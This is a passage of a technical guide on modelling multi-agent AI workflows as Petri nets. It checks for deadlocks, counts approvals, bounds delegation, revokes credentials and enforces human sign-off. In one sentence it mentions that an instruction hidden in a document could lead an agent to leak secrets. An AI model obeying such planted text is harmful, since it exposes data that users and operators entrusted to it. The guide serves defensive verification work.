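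Free choice can also make a deadlock test too lenient. An optional release, like the philosophers' option to put down a fork, removes the deadlock from the net even if no agent ever uses it. The designer should therefore include optional actions when looking for ways to reach a bad marking, but leave them out when checking whether the agents can get stuck.

### Common mistakes and how they show

Missing branches are the most dangerous mistakes because they make the test result look better than it should. Suppose A's call to the staging server can fail, and the runtime then sends A back to its starting point without releasing anything. Modelling this failure needs a seventh transition, which moves a token from A2 to A0. After it fires, both agents are at their starting points and both resources are permanently unavailable, so no transition is enabled. An analysis of the net without the seventh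 transition would miss this deadlock. A simple check is to confirm that every place representing a call in progress has an outgoing transition for failure as well as for success.

A branch missing from the net may go unnoticed until the agents run. In Gu and Zhu's design, the runtime updates the net as events occur. If an event matches no enabled transition, the runtime stops admitting new actions and alerts a human, because the marking may no longer describe the system.

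Timeouts need care because a call can continue after the agent has stopped waiting for it. If the timeout transition returns the token to R2 immediately, the staging server appears free in the model while the old call is still running there. The timeout transition should instead let the agent continue and put a token in a place such as *abandoned call*. When the call actually ends, a separate finish transition removes that token and returns the one for R2. If the call may never end, the designer adds another transition that moves the *abandoned call* token to a place with no outgoing transitions. Without this addition, the finish transition stays enabled and the deadlock test doesn't detect the problem.

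A forgotten release leaves agents waiting for a resource that nobody is using. If the arc from a₃ to R1 is missing, A can complete one round, but then R1 stays empty and neither agent can complete another. The error shows in the equation for R1 without any search, because a₃ now reduces its sum from 1 to 0. The designer has to find out whether the drawing or the deployment lacks the release. Zhang and Liu's checker inserts certain missing releases automatically, which is reasonable for a program still being designed, but in a model of an existing deployment it could hide a real fault. The opposite error is to return too much, as when a reader takes one token of a read-write lock and returns three. The lock then gains two tokens each time, so its place is unbounded and two agents can eventually write at once.

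As in the budget example, a correct end can look like a deadlock. Suppose A and B each do their job once, so that a₃ and b₃ put their tokens into *A done* and *B done* instead of back into A0 and B0. When both have finished, no transition is enabled. Zhang and Liu report a deadlock only if at least one thread has not reached its end. Under that rule alone, a run in which both agents finish but one has kept a lock would pass, so they can also include in a program's goals that every lock be free. In the example, the intended end is the marking with one token each in *A done*, *B done*, R1 and R2. For Gu and Zhu, the ends also include markings in which an agent stops without acting or hands the task to a human. If the designer omits these, the test reports every such stop or handover as a fault.

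Some designers might add a final transition that fires forever, so that the net never stops. This is safe only if the transition needs a token from every agent's *done* place and from every lock. If it needs only *A done*, it also keeps the net active when another agent is stuck. A monitoring agent that checks for news in an endless loop has the same effect. In one of Zhang and Liu's test programs, two threads block each other while a third keeps running. Their deadlock check misses this, and so does their check that the program's goals are reachable, because that check only tests whether some run succeeds. Searching for cycles in which the program never completes does find the problem. A designer can also find it by checking, for A and B separately, whether the agent can still finish from every reachable marking.

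## Modelling permission grants, approvals and delegation

Permissions are also modelled as places. A token in *A may deploy* means that agent A may deploy. A lock always becomes available again after use, but a permission may not. An approval for one release should be gone once the agent has released, while read access to a repository usually lasts. The designer therefore has to decide, for each permission, whether the action consumes the token or only tests for it. Gu and Zhu include this choice in every precondition of a transition.

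### Spending a permission or testing it

A transition spends a permission if it takes a token from the permission's place and does not return it. It tests the permission if it takes the token and puts it straight back. Suppose *approve* adds a token to the place *approved*, and *deploy* needs one. A human approves twice, and the agent then tries to deploy three times:

| Tokens in *approved* | *deploy* spends | *deploy* tests |
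|---|---|---|
| After two approvals | 2 | 2 |
| After the first deployment | 1 | 2 |
| After the second deployment | 0 | 2 |
| After the third deployment | not enabled | 2 |

In the testing net, a single approval would have been enough for all three deployments, or for three hundred.

The limit in the spending net follows from the state equation. Write y(t) for the number of times transition t has fired. The row for *approved* is

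M(*approved*) = M₀(*approved*) + y(*approve*) − y(*deploy*).

No place can hold a negative number of tokens, so

y(*deploy*) ≤ M₀(*approved*) + y(*approve*).

The number of deployments never exceeds the number of approvals plus the number of initial tokens. This limit holds at every point of a run because the equation holds after every firing. Two approvals and two deployments can occur in six orders, of which the spending net allows two, (approve, approve, deploy, deploy) and (approve, deploy, approve, deploy). The testing net also allows (approve, deploy, deploy, approve), in which the second deployment comes before its approval. When *deploy* only tests, its entry in the incidence matrix is 0, so y(*deploy*) drops out of the equation, which then puts no limit on deployments.

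Gu and Zhu point out that this proof doesn't list any markings, so it covers any number of approvals. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no counter, so it cannot enforce the rule for an unlimited number of approvals. Suppose an automaton with k states could. There are k + 1 possible histories with between 0 and k approvals and no deployments, so two of them, with m and n approvals and m < n, must end in the same state. From that state, the automaton either allows n deployments in both cases or forbids them in both. But the rule allows n deployments after n approvals and forbids them after m.

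An automaton can enforce the rule up to a limit fixed in advance. For at most 100 unused approvals it needs 101 states, and for two independent kinds of approval with that limit it needs 101² = 10,201, where a net needs two places. A search through the net's markings would also have to cover all 10,201, but the counting rule can be checked without a search. The simplest such automaton is a flag that is either "approved" or "not approved". If a runtime reads the flag without clearing it, an agent can use one approval repeatedly. In a net of that runtime, *deploy* tests the permission without consuming it, even if the written policy allows one deployment per approval.

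For a tool call with a separate start and finish, the start should spend the approval, because the runtime can refuse a start but not a finish. If the finish spent it, two deployments could start on one approval, and the second would complete whatever the net allowed. Failed calls need a decision as well. If a failure returns the approval, the rule becomes

y(*start*) − y(*fail*) ≤ M₀(*approved*) + y(*approve*),

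which limits the deployments that are running or have succeeded, but not the attempts. An agent could retry forever on one approval. That may be acceptable for a call that fails cleanly, and much less so for one that can leave a half-finished release behind.

### Binding an approval to one artefact

Plain tokens don't record what the human approved. If a human approves build X and the agent deploys build Y, the token counts are correct but the deployment is unauthorised. A coloured net can distinguish the two builds because its tokens carry data, called colours. Each place has a set of allowed colours. A transition has variables, and a choice of values for them is called a binding. The transition can fire in a binding only if its guard, a condition on those values, is true.

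In Gu and Zhu's design, the colour of an approval is the digest of the approved artefact, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes when the file does. The guard of the deploying transition requires this digest to match that of the artefact being deployed. The runtime computes the second digest itself, so the agent cannot just assert that the two match. The counting rule then holds separately for each digest. The design does not protect against a human who approves a malicious artefact, since the net records only which artefact the human approved.

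When every colour set is finite, the coloured net unfolds into an equivalent place/transition net. Each pair of a place and a colour becomes a plain place, and each pair of a transition and a permitted binding becomes a plain transition. Take three builds and a coloured net with the places *built*, *approved* and *deployed*:

- *approve* reads a build in *built* and puts a token with the same digest into *approved*.
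- *deploy* takes a build from *built* and an approval from *approved*, and puts the build into *deployed*.

The three coloured places unfold into nine plain ones, and *Approve* unfolds into three transitions. *Deploy* has two variables, the build's digest and the approval's, so it has nine bindings. The guard allows only the three in which the two digests match. Without it, the other six would deploy a build on another build's approval.

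Colours can also express the rule that no agent may review its own work, which the identical tokens in the previous section's shared rings could not. If the token for a piece of work carries its author's name, the reviewing transition can have the guard "reviewer ≠ author". With three agents, six of the nine bindings of reviewer and author satisfy the guard.

The price is size. If an approval records the agent (A or B), the build (X or Y) and the target (staging or production), its place unfolds into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 places, and every further field multiplies the number again. The markings grow faster still. If each possible approval can be present or absent independently of the others, the numbers are:

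| Two-valued fields in an approval | Plain places | Possible markings of these places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

Unfolding a net over all possible digests is impractical, so the designer replaces them with a few representative values. Two made-up digests are usually enough to check whether an approval for one build can release another, because the net treats all digests alike.

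### Delegation that moves or copies a grant

An agent that hands part of its job to another often has to hand over a permission too. It can give its own grant away or give the other agent a copy. With the places *A may* and *B may*, the arcs are:

| Delegation | Takes a token from | Puts a token into |
|---|---|---|
| *move* | *A may* | *B may* |
| *copy* | *A may* | *A may*, *B may* |

Moving keeps the total number of grants constant. Copying starts from one token in *A may* and none in *B may*, written (1, 0), and leads to

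(1, 0) → (1, 1) → (1, 2) → (1, 3) → …

A always keeps its grant, so *copy* is always enabled and *B may* is unbounded.

Whether this matters depends on how B uses the permission. If B's action spends a token, copying defeats the counting rule. Suppose both agents can deploy, and let y(*deploy*) count the deployments of both. Adding the rows for *A may* and *B may*, with approvals going to A, gives

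y(*deploy*) ≤ initial grants + y(*approve*) + y(*copy*).

One approval and three copies permit four deployments. Under *move*, the delegations cancel out of the sum, so the original rule holds again. If B's action tests for the permission without consuming it, one token allows the same actions as ten, and the unboundedness comes from how the net is drawn. The designer can remove it by adding a place, *B lacks grant*, which starts with one token that *copy* consumes.

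In most credential schemes for agents, an agent delegates access by giving out a copy of its credential and keeping the original. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses a credential called a Macaroon. Any holder can add restrictions to a Macaroon, but removing one invalidates the signature. In the paper's running example, the request is "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?", and the coordinating agent starts with access to the projects service and the personnel service. It gives one agent a copy restricted to projects, keeps its own broader credential, and later gives a second agent a copy restricted to personnel data. A service accepts an action only if every restriction added along the chain permits it, and the user and every agent in the chain hold the necessary permission themselves.

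Authority in such a chain can only narrow, which limits what each copy allows but doesn't by itself limit what all the copies allow together. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, describe a user who gives a travel-planning agent a budget of 5,000 dollars. The planner passes a reduced budget of 1,500 dollars to the agent that books flights, and also delegates hotels, restaurants and local transport. If the planner gave each of the four agents 1,500 dollars, every grant would be narrower than its own, so a service that checks one chain at a time would accept them all, even though they total 6,000 dollars. In a Petri net where each token stands for 100 dollars, the planner starts with 50 tokens. If each delegation moves 15 of them out of the planner's budget, only five are left after three delegations,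 so the fourth is not enabled.

Total use can also be limited without moving a permission from one agent to another. Each agent holds a copy, which its actions test but do not consume, and every action spends a token from one shared place, *uses left*. The runtime then has to keep one shared count and check it before each action. *CAPMAS* avoids contacting a central service at each delegation, and adding a restriction takes 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for OAuth Token Exchange, a common alternative. Its services still check with the central authority before they act, however, so the count could be kept there. This would add little delay at present, since an average request in the prototype took 10.8 seconds, about 10 of which went on the language model.

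### Combinations that no agent may hold

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that can both read secrets and send data outside the company can leak those secrets, by mistake or because of an instruction hidden in a document. Rules that keep such permissions apart are called separation of duties. In a net, such a rule is expressed as a marking that must not be coverable. For agent B, that marking has one token in *B may read secrets* and one in *B may send out*.

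Delegation makes this marking easy to overlook. If agent A can copy its reading permission to B, and agent C can copy its sending permission to B, two firings cover the marking by giving B both permissions, although each delegation looks reasonable on its own. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that delegation in multi-agent deployments can branch and merge in this way. Narrowing permissions as they are delegated doesn't help, because it works along a single chain and B received its permissions through two. In *CAPMAS*, B could read with one credential and send with the other. A language model also compares each action with the user's original request and might detect the problem, but Veski and colleagues describe that check as a heuristic defence.

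The starting permissions may vary from run to run. *CAPMAS* picks them for each request by comparing the user's wording with descriptions of the available permissions. Instead of testing every possible selection, the designer can first test the net with all the permissions the agents could receive. Extra tokens never disable a transition in a place/transition net, so if the forbidden marking is not coverable from this full set, it is not coverable from any smaller set. A marking that is coverable from the full set may not be coverable from a smaller one, so a positive result may need further checks on the smaller sets.

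The forbidden marking should cover what an agent knows as well as what it is currently allowed to do. Suppose B reads the secrets, gives up the reading permission and then receives the sending permission. It never holds both permissions at once, but the secrets are still in its context. The designer therefore adds a place *B has seen secrets*, which keeps its token, and forbids any marking with tokens in both that place and *B may send out*. If B can also write to C, another transition checks for a token in *B has seen secrets* without removing it and puts a token into *C has seen secrets*. The designer then also forbids a token in *C has seen secrets* while C has permission to send.

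Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, looks for combinations across agents with a graph instead of a net. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the link's potential impact reaches a threshold set by the organisation. The impact depends on how far apart the agents' resources lie in the organisation and how sensitive they are. The method then flags three patterns:

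- An agent approves another's access and can also influence it.
- An agent can influence the one that approves its own access.
- Influence connects agents whose combined reach covers two domains that policy keeps apart.

Analysing a net can take much more computation than analysing the graph. For n agents with m actions each, finding the arrows takes at most n(n − 1)m² comparisons of actions, and searching along them takes time proportional to n³ at worst. But the graph doesn't record the order of events. If B always sends its last message to C before it reads any secrets, the graph still has an arrow from B to C, whereas a net can show that nothing leaks by that route.

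The threshold can also leave existing links out of the graph. In Parisel's worked example with ten agents, only four of the five links become arrows. The fifth, from an agent that decides on releases back to the one that requests them, scores about 0.014, below the threshold of about 0.219. Such a graph seems most useful as a first pass over a large organisation, to find the groups of agents worth modelling as a Petri net.

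### Withdrawing a permission

Revoking a single grant needs only a transition that removes its token. Revoking every copy of a grant is harder, because a transition removes a fixed number of tokens and the number of copies may be unknown. The transition can fire repeatedly, but nothing forces it to continue until all the copies are gone. Later steps can't be made to wait for that either, because anything a place/transition net can do with no copies left, it can also do with one left.

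One remedy is a reset arc, which empties a place whatever it holds. This goes beyond place/transition nets, and no algorithm can decide reachability for every net with such arcs. The other is a fixed bound. Suppose B can hold at most three copies, and *free* counts the unused slots, as for a mailbox with limited room. Three transitions then cover every case:

| Transition | Takes from *copies* | Takes from *free* | Puts into *free* |
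|---|---|---|---|
| *revoke one* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *revoke two* | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| *revoke three* | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Only the transition that matches the actual number of copies is enabled, and it removes all of them.

A designer can also leave the copies where they are and make them useless, as *CAPMAS* does. All copies made for one user request carry the same request number, which the central authority can invalidate. In the net, every action tests a shared place *request valid* as well as the agent's own grant, and revocation removes the single token from *request valid*. This needs neither a reset arc nor a bound. But if a later request puts a token back into the same place, the old copies become usable again. The real system avoids this by giving each request a new number. The net needs a new colour for each request, which is possible only if the number of requests in the model is limited.

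Revocation of this kind depends on the service asking someone. When a service checks a credential entirely offline, revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible", according to Subramanian and Sengupta. They suggest three ways round the problem, and each changes the net differently:

- Credentials expire after, say, five minutes, and agents have to renew them. A place/transition net has no clock, so expiry becomes a transition that may fire at any time or not at all. The marking in which the user has revoked the grant and the agent can still act is coverable, as it is in reality until the five minutes are up.
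- Each credential names its parent, and the service checks the whole chain. The action then tests one validity place for every link, and removing a token anywhere in the chain disables everything below it.
- The issuer publishes a cryptographic summary of all valid credentials. Every credential then has a validity place of its own.

None of these stops a deployment that has already started. A designer who needs to be able to stop one has to include a later step that the runtime can block.

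Permissions tied to a task are simpler to model. Atluri and Huang (2000) studied business workflows that grant people access only while they carry out a task. A net can do the same if the transition that starts a task adds the grant and the transition that ends the task removes it. Atluri and Huang extended their model to roles and separation of duties, and used Petri net techniques to analyse its safety.

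### When agents can create other agents

The examples so far have a fixed set of named agents. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modelled access control without that restriction. Their model is a matrix with a row for each subject (an active party such as a process), a column for each object (such as a file), and a set of rights in each cell. Commands test whether certain rights are present and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give another subject the right to read it, which in the terms used here copies a tested permission. Their safety question is whether some sequence of commands can add a given right to a cell that did not have it.

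No algorithm can answer this question for every such system. The proof makes the matrix imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each subject represents a cell of the tape. The subject's rights over itself record the symbol in that cell and, if the machine is reading the cell, the machine's current state. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order, and a command creates a new subject when the machine moves past the last cell. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide whether this happens for every Turing machine.

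This result does not apply to a place/transition net because such a net cannot create new places. It can count an unlimited number of helper agents as identical tokens, but it cannot record which helper owns which, so it could not keep the tape in order. A coloured net can record ownership by giving each new agent its own name, but if the number of names is unlimited, the net no longer unfolds into a finite one. The same difficulty can arise in runtimes that let agents start further agents, if permissions depend on which agent started which. The designer can cap the number of named agents, ideally at a limit the runtime enforces.

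A cap makes the question decidable but still hard. Harrison and colleagues proved that, without commands that create anything, the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the worst cases take exponential time. Even three agents, four resources and two kinds of right give 24 possible entries, and so 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible matrices. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command does only one thing, but considered such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later showed that the proof for these systems wrongly ignored deletions, which can matter because entering a right counts as a leak only if the cell lacks it just before. They repaired the proof, and showed that the general question stays undecidable when asked about a particular subject and object,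 the version closest to asking whether *B may deploy* can ever hold a token.

Harrison and colleagues did not think their result should discourage anyone from checking particular systems or restricted classes of them. Researchers tried Petri nets, among other tools, on more restricted models. For instance, *A Petri Net Representation of the Take-Grant Model* (Dacier, 1993) deals with a scheme in which subjects take rights from one another and grant them.

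Harrison and colleagues' 1976 paper also recommends removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing whether access can spread. Otherwise, if the owner of a file can give anyone access, the test will always show that access can spread, which is true but useless. To apply this advice to agents, the designer can leave out of the net the transition with which a trusted human grants the permission in question, then check whether B can still obtain it. The agents' own delegating transitions should stay in.

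## Obtaining the net from a real deployment

The nets in the previous sections were small enough to draw by hand. For a real deployment, a designer can write the workflow as a net and let that net run the agents, extract the net from the code of an agent framework, or have a language model write it. All three methods still require a person to supply some facts about the deployment.

### Letting the net run the agents

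If the coordinating software executes the net directly, nobody has to keep a separate model consistent with the program. A step starts only when the net enables its transition, so the designer tests the same net that later controls the agents. The software company HASH coordinates its agents this way. *Petri Net-Powered Agents* (Ma, 2026) describes the net as the plan for the whole job.

Before the agents start, HASH can check whether the job always reaches an end and whether human approval always comes before certain actions. When an agent fails or a reviewer rejects its work, HASH can repeat the analysis from the new marking. Ma also wants to estimate how long a job will take, but this requires assumed durations and success rates, which a place/transition net does not contain. Ma does not report how many faults the analysis has found.

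In Agentic-Nets, a framework by Leu, every transition has one of six types: PASS, MAP, HTTP, LLM, AGENT or COMMAND. The types separate the predictable part of a workflow from the part that depends on a language model. Leu limits the unpredictable part, for example by capping an agent's rounds, so that arguments about safety and boundedness do not depend on which model is used. The evidence so far is a preliminary analytical evaluation and one case study of a pipeline that extracts and validates knowledge. The types also help with modelling by marking where the net needs free choice. But an AGENT transition can contain a loop of tool calls, and the designer has to split the transition up before any conflict inside the loop can appear in the net.

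*Beyond Prompt Chaining* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2025) proposes TB-CSPN, an architecture in which the tokens of a coloured net carry topics. A language model extracts the topics from a text, and fixed rules then decide which agent acts next. The article's preprint reports that TB-CSPN took 62.5% less time than LangGraph-style orchestration and used 66.7% fewer model calls, with equal reliability. It also reports a 167% rise in throughput, but this restates the time saving, because a job that takes 37.5% of the time can run 2.67 times as often.

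These savings come from coordinating the agents without model calls, so fixed rules without a Petri net might achieve them too. LangGraph itself lets developers connect steps in a fixed order, with no model call to choose the next step. Borghoff and colleagues argue that the coloured net makes formal verification possible, but they measured speed and cost, not deadlock.

Running the net directly suits new deployments best, because an existing one would need new coordination code. The net also controls only the actions that pass through it. If an agent has a general command-line tool, the agent can change a shared file in the middle of a step without taking any token.

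### Extracting a graph from framework code

Many existing deployments use a framework that holds the workflow as a graph of steps and connections, which a program can read without running any agent. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does this for LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. LangGraph developers list the connections explicitly. For CrewAI, its extractor works them out from a list of tasks and a setting for sequential or hierarchical work. For AutoGen, it can use the order in which agents speak, and for Google's kit, it uses how agents are nested.

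Agentproof then makes six checks:

- Every exit is reachable from the start.
- Every step that the workflow can reach has a path to an exit.
- Every step other than an exit has an outgoing connection.
- Every connection out of a router, a step that chooses a branch, is conditional.
- The graph contains a human step. A stricter, optional version requires one on every path to a sensitive tool.
- Every tool step names its tools.

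The checks took about 105 milliseconds on a graph of 5,000 steps. Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which they wrote to include known mistakes. Five had a structural defect such as a dead end, and ten had no human step. These results show what the tool can detect but don't measure how common the defects are. A further check compares every path with rules about the order of events. It found that an email workflow could skip human review, a flaw that had not appeared in ten random runs of that workflow.

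Chen and colleagues collected 861 fault reports that developers had filed on the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks. They classified 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how the developer had put the steps together. Only about a quarter of these bugs are visible from the connections between steps alone. The rest depend on how steps behave, such as whether a step can start without a certain input. Their analyser, APSIS, therefore labels the graph with this behaviour.

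Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 buggy workflows and the corrected version of each. It raised an alarm on 84% of the buggy versions (its recall), and 91% of its alarms were on buggy versions (its precision). Recall was only 50% when APSIS used the connections without the labels:

| Kind of bug | Example | Recall without labels | Recall with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled or runaway workflow | A loop has no exit | 24% | 81% |
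| Broken data handoff | No later step accepts a step's output | 79% | 84% |
| Misrouted dispatch | A router names a step that does not exist | 64% | 88% |
| Corrupted shared state | Parallel steps overwrite each other's results | 31% | 81% |
| Unwired subflow | A nested workflow lacks a required input | 77% | 85% |
| Role or interrupt violation | A coordinator has tools of its own | 78% | 89% |

These figures are somewhat generous, because an alarm counts even if it came from a detector for another kind of bug. Still, the frameworks' own validators flagged none of the 135 buggy workflows. Three language models acting as judges flagged 77% to 88% of them, but also raised alarms on 49% to 67% of the corrected versions, compared with 8% for APSIS. The best evidence for APSIS is that it found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 software projects outside this collection. The maintainers fixed 33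 and confirmed the other three.

When a router can choose among several known steps, APSIS allows any of them, as a net does with free choice. If agents create new steps or connections during a run, no extraction can determine the full graph in advance.

### What the graphs lack

Agentproof and APSIS produce graphs that show which step can follow which, not Petri nets. A Petri net also has to show how many tokens each step takes and from where, so the designer has to supply joins, rules for merging concurrent writes, and capacities.

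When two connections lead into one step, the designer must find out whether the step waits for both predecessors. If it does, it needs a join like the one for parallel tool calls. If either predecessor can start the step, both put their tokens into one shared place and the step takes a single token. Agentproof follows one path at a time, so its checks cannot express waiting for both. APSIS records which steps wait.

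In LangGraph, the answer also depends on timing. LangGraph runs all the steps that are due in parallel, in rounds called supersteps, and starts the next superstep when they have all finished. If a developer draws two separate connections into a step, the step runs once if both predecessors finish in the same superstep and twice if they finish in different ones. APSIS found a bug of this kind in the SurfSense project.

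Merging matters because LangGraph's steps share data through named channels. A channel can have a reducer, a function that combines the values written to it in the same superstep. An example workflow in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit had parallel steps that wrote summaries to a channel without a reducer. In some cases one summary silently replaced another, and in others the run stopped with an error.

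APSIS detects such clashes by looking for two concurrent steps that write to the same channel. Chen and colleagues define two steps as concurrent if neither can reach the other along the connections. This definition can flag the two branches of a router even if only one of them ever runs, and it can miss a clash between two parallel steps inside a loop, because each can reach the other in the next round. In a net, the designer can instead test whether a marking with both steps due is coverable.

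Neither graph includes capacities, such as the number of locks, servers or simultaneous requests. These are usually in the infrastructure configuration or a provider's terms, and the designer has to look them up and add a place for each.

### A LangGraph workflow as a net

Suppose a developer wants to release software once the tests have run and the owner has signed off a security scan. In LangGraph, the code might look like this:

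```python
class State(TypedDict):
    report: str                      # no reducer

g = StateGraph(State)
g.add_node("tests", run_tests)       # writes to report
g.add_node("scan", run_scan)         # writes to report
g.add_node("sign_off", ask_owner)    # waits for the owner
g.add_node("deploy", deploy)
g.add_edge(START, "tests")
g.add_edge(START, "scan")
g.add_edge("scan", "sign_off")
g.add_edge("tests", "deploy")
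g.add_edge("sign_off", "deploy")
g.add_edge("deploy", END)
```

The simplest net has one transition per step, plus one to begin the run. At the start, only *start* holds a token.

| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token into |
|---|---|---|
| *begin* | *start* | *tests due*, *scan due* |
| *tests* | *tests due* | *deploy due* |
| *scan* | *scan due* | *sign-off due* |
| *sign off* | *sign-off due* | *deploy due* |
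| *deploy* | *deploy due* | *deployed* |

This table already contains a decision about the join. An extractor that knew only the connections might assume that *deploy* waits for both predecessors. It would then replace *deploy due* with two places, *tests done* and *signed off*, and *deploy* would take a token from each. In that net,

M(*start*) + M(*scan due*) + M(*sign-off due*) + M(*signed off*) + M(*deployed*) = 1,

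so *deployed* and *sign-off due* can never both hold a token. The net would seem to prove that no release goes out while the owner is still deciding.

LangGraph behaves like the net in the table, because the tests finish one superstep before the sign-off. Firing *begin*, *tests*, *scan* and *deploy* leaves one token in *deployed* and one in *sign-off due*. The release goes out before the owner has answered, and *deploy* fires again after the sign-off. To make *deploy* wait, the developer has to replace the two connections with a single one that lists both predecessors, `g.add_edge(["tests", "sign_off"], "deploy")`.

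The extractor also has to infer which steps involve a human. For LangGraph, Agentproof looks for the word "human" in a step's name, so it would classify `sign_off` as a language model call and report that the workflow has no human step. If the step were named `human_sign_off`, the basic check would pass, even though the release can still go out too early. The stricter check would correctly flag the path through `tests`. But it would also flag the corrected code, because that path still has no human step and the check does not account for the fact that *deploy* waits.

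The graph also doesn't show what happens if the owner refuses. Only one connection leaves `sign_off`, so the deployment follows it whatever the owner answers, unless the function `ask_owner` stops the run. The designer has to read that function to find out. If it does stop the run, the net needs another transition, which moves the token from *sign-off due* to a place called *refused*.

The clash over `report` needs extra places too. The designer adds *report unwritten*, *report written* and *report clash*, puts one token in the first, and gives *tests* and *scan* two versions each. The first version moves the token from *report unwritten* to *report written*. The second takes the token from *report written*, puts it back and adds one to *report clash*. Whichever step finishes second can only use the second version, so *report clash* is coverable. If the channel had a reducer that appended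 each result to a list, both writes would survive and the net would not need these places.

When a superstep ends, another transition should return the token to *report unwritten*, so that a later write does not count as a clash. This is easy here because the steps in each superstep are fixed. In a workflow with many branches, the designer may prefer to leave the supersteps out. The net then lets steps run in more orders than LangGraph does. This can cause false alarms. It cannot hide a forbidden marking, but it can hide a deadlock if a step waits for something that only a step in the next superstep provides.

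Finally, the code doesn't limit how many runs can happen at once. Two tokens in *start* would represent two runs, but *deploy* in the corrected net could then combine the tests of one release with the sign-off of another. LangGraph keeps the data of separate runs apart, so that combination would be a false alarm. To avoid it, the designer can analyse one run at a time or give each run's tokens their own colour. If all runs deploy to the same server, the net also needs a place that represents the server and is shared by all runs.

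### Having a language model write the net

A language model can read function bodies, prompts and design documents, so it may be able to supply facts that an extractor misses. In Zhang and Liu's method, the model turns a description in ordinary language into a structured file instead of writing the net directly. The file names every shared resource, states which lock protects which variable and gives every statement an identifier. One program checks the file against 61 rules, and another translates it into a net by a fixed procedure. If a search of the net finds a fault, the model receives the identifiers of the statements involved and revises the file.

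Zhang and Liu tested five models on nine small programs, allowing up to five rounds to produce a valid file and five more to repair it. Six of the program descriptions implied a fault, such as two threads taking locks in opposite orders. The column "Fault present" shows how many of the valid files for these six contained the implied fault. The repair test used five faulty files that Zhang and Liu supplied.

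| Model | Valid files | Average rounds to a valid file | Fault present | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 9 of 9 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 9 of 9 | 1.3 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 9 | 1.6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 of 9 | 1.9 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 9 | 2.4 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In the three files without the expected fault, the model wrote a safer order of locks than the description implied. Zhang and Liu consider this harmless, which is reasonable when developers will build the program from the file. For an existing deployment it would be a serious error, because the net would pass the deadlock test while the deployment could still deadlock. The test programs were also small, with at most 218 reachable states.

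Language models may also describe a textbook version of a system instead of the real one. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* presents a benchmark that tests for this, using TLA+ rather than Petri nets. Models specify eleven real systems, and the benchmark checks whether they describe the actual system or repeat its reference paper. A designer who asks a model for a net of a familiar kind of workflow might likewise get the textbook version.

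Once a net exists, a language model could also be used to analyse it. *PetriBench* measured how well models do this, using automatically generated nets with known answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for selected models, each at the highest reasoning effort tested. The last three columns cover only the hard nets.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Deadlock | Boundedness | Counting markings |
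|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4 | 90.9 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.7 | 83.8 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 54.5 | 72.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.3 | 80.9 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.0 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.8 | 74.5 | 41.3 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8 | 34.0 | 27.3 | 48.0 | 40.5 | 6.8 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | about 0 |

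On the hard nets, most of these models did little or no better than guessing whether a net was bounded. Newer models may do better, but even the best model here on deadlock was wrong on 8% of the nets. An analysis program makes no such errors on a net it can search completely.

More reasoning effort generally improved the scores, but in a sample of 2,960 wrong answers, it mainly reduced errors of search and inference. Errors in applying the net's basic rules, such as misreading an arc, remained about as common. The net's format also made some difference. Averaged over four models, accuracy on the hard nets was 29.9% with a compact list of arcs, 36.0% with JSON, and 36.5% with PNML, a standard XML format for Petri nets. PNML took more than twice as many model tokens as JSON.

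A model's answer is safe to use when a program can check it. Hu and Mercangöz (2026), in *A Two-Stage Reflection and Reprompting Framework*, asked models for a sequence of firings that leads from one marking to another in a net of a factory. A simulator replayed each sequence. If it failed, the model received a report on the error, wrote an analysis of what had gone wrong and tried again, up to ten attempts in all. Each model had 30 runs, five on each of six problems:

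| Model | Correct on the first attempt | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

A sequence that passes the replay proves that the marking is reachable, however the model found it. All six problems had a solution, so they did not cover the case where a marking is unreachable. If a model finds no sequence that reaches a forbidden marking, one may still exist, so a designer who wants to rule the marking out needs an analysis program.

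In building the net, a model seems most useful for answering narrow questions that extraction leaves open, such as which functions write to `report` or whether `ask_owner` stops the run after a refusal. The designer can check each answer against a few lines of code. If the answer is still unclear, the designer can test a net for each possibility, as with the two versions of *deploy*, and see whether the results differ.

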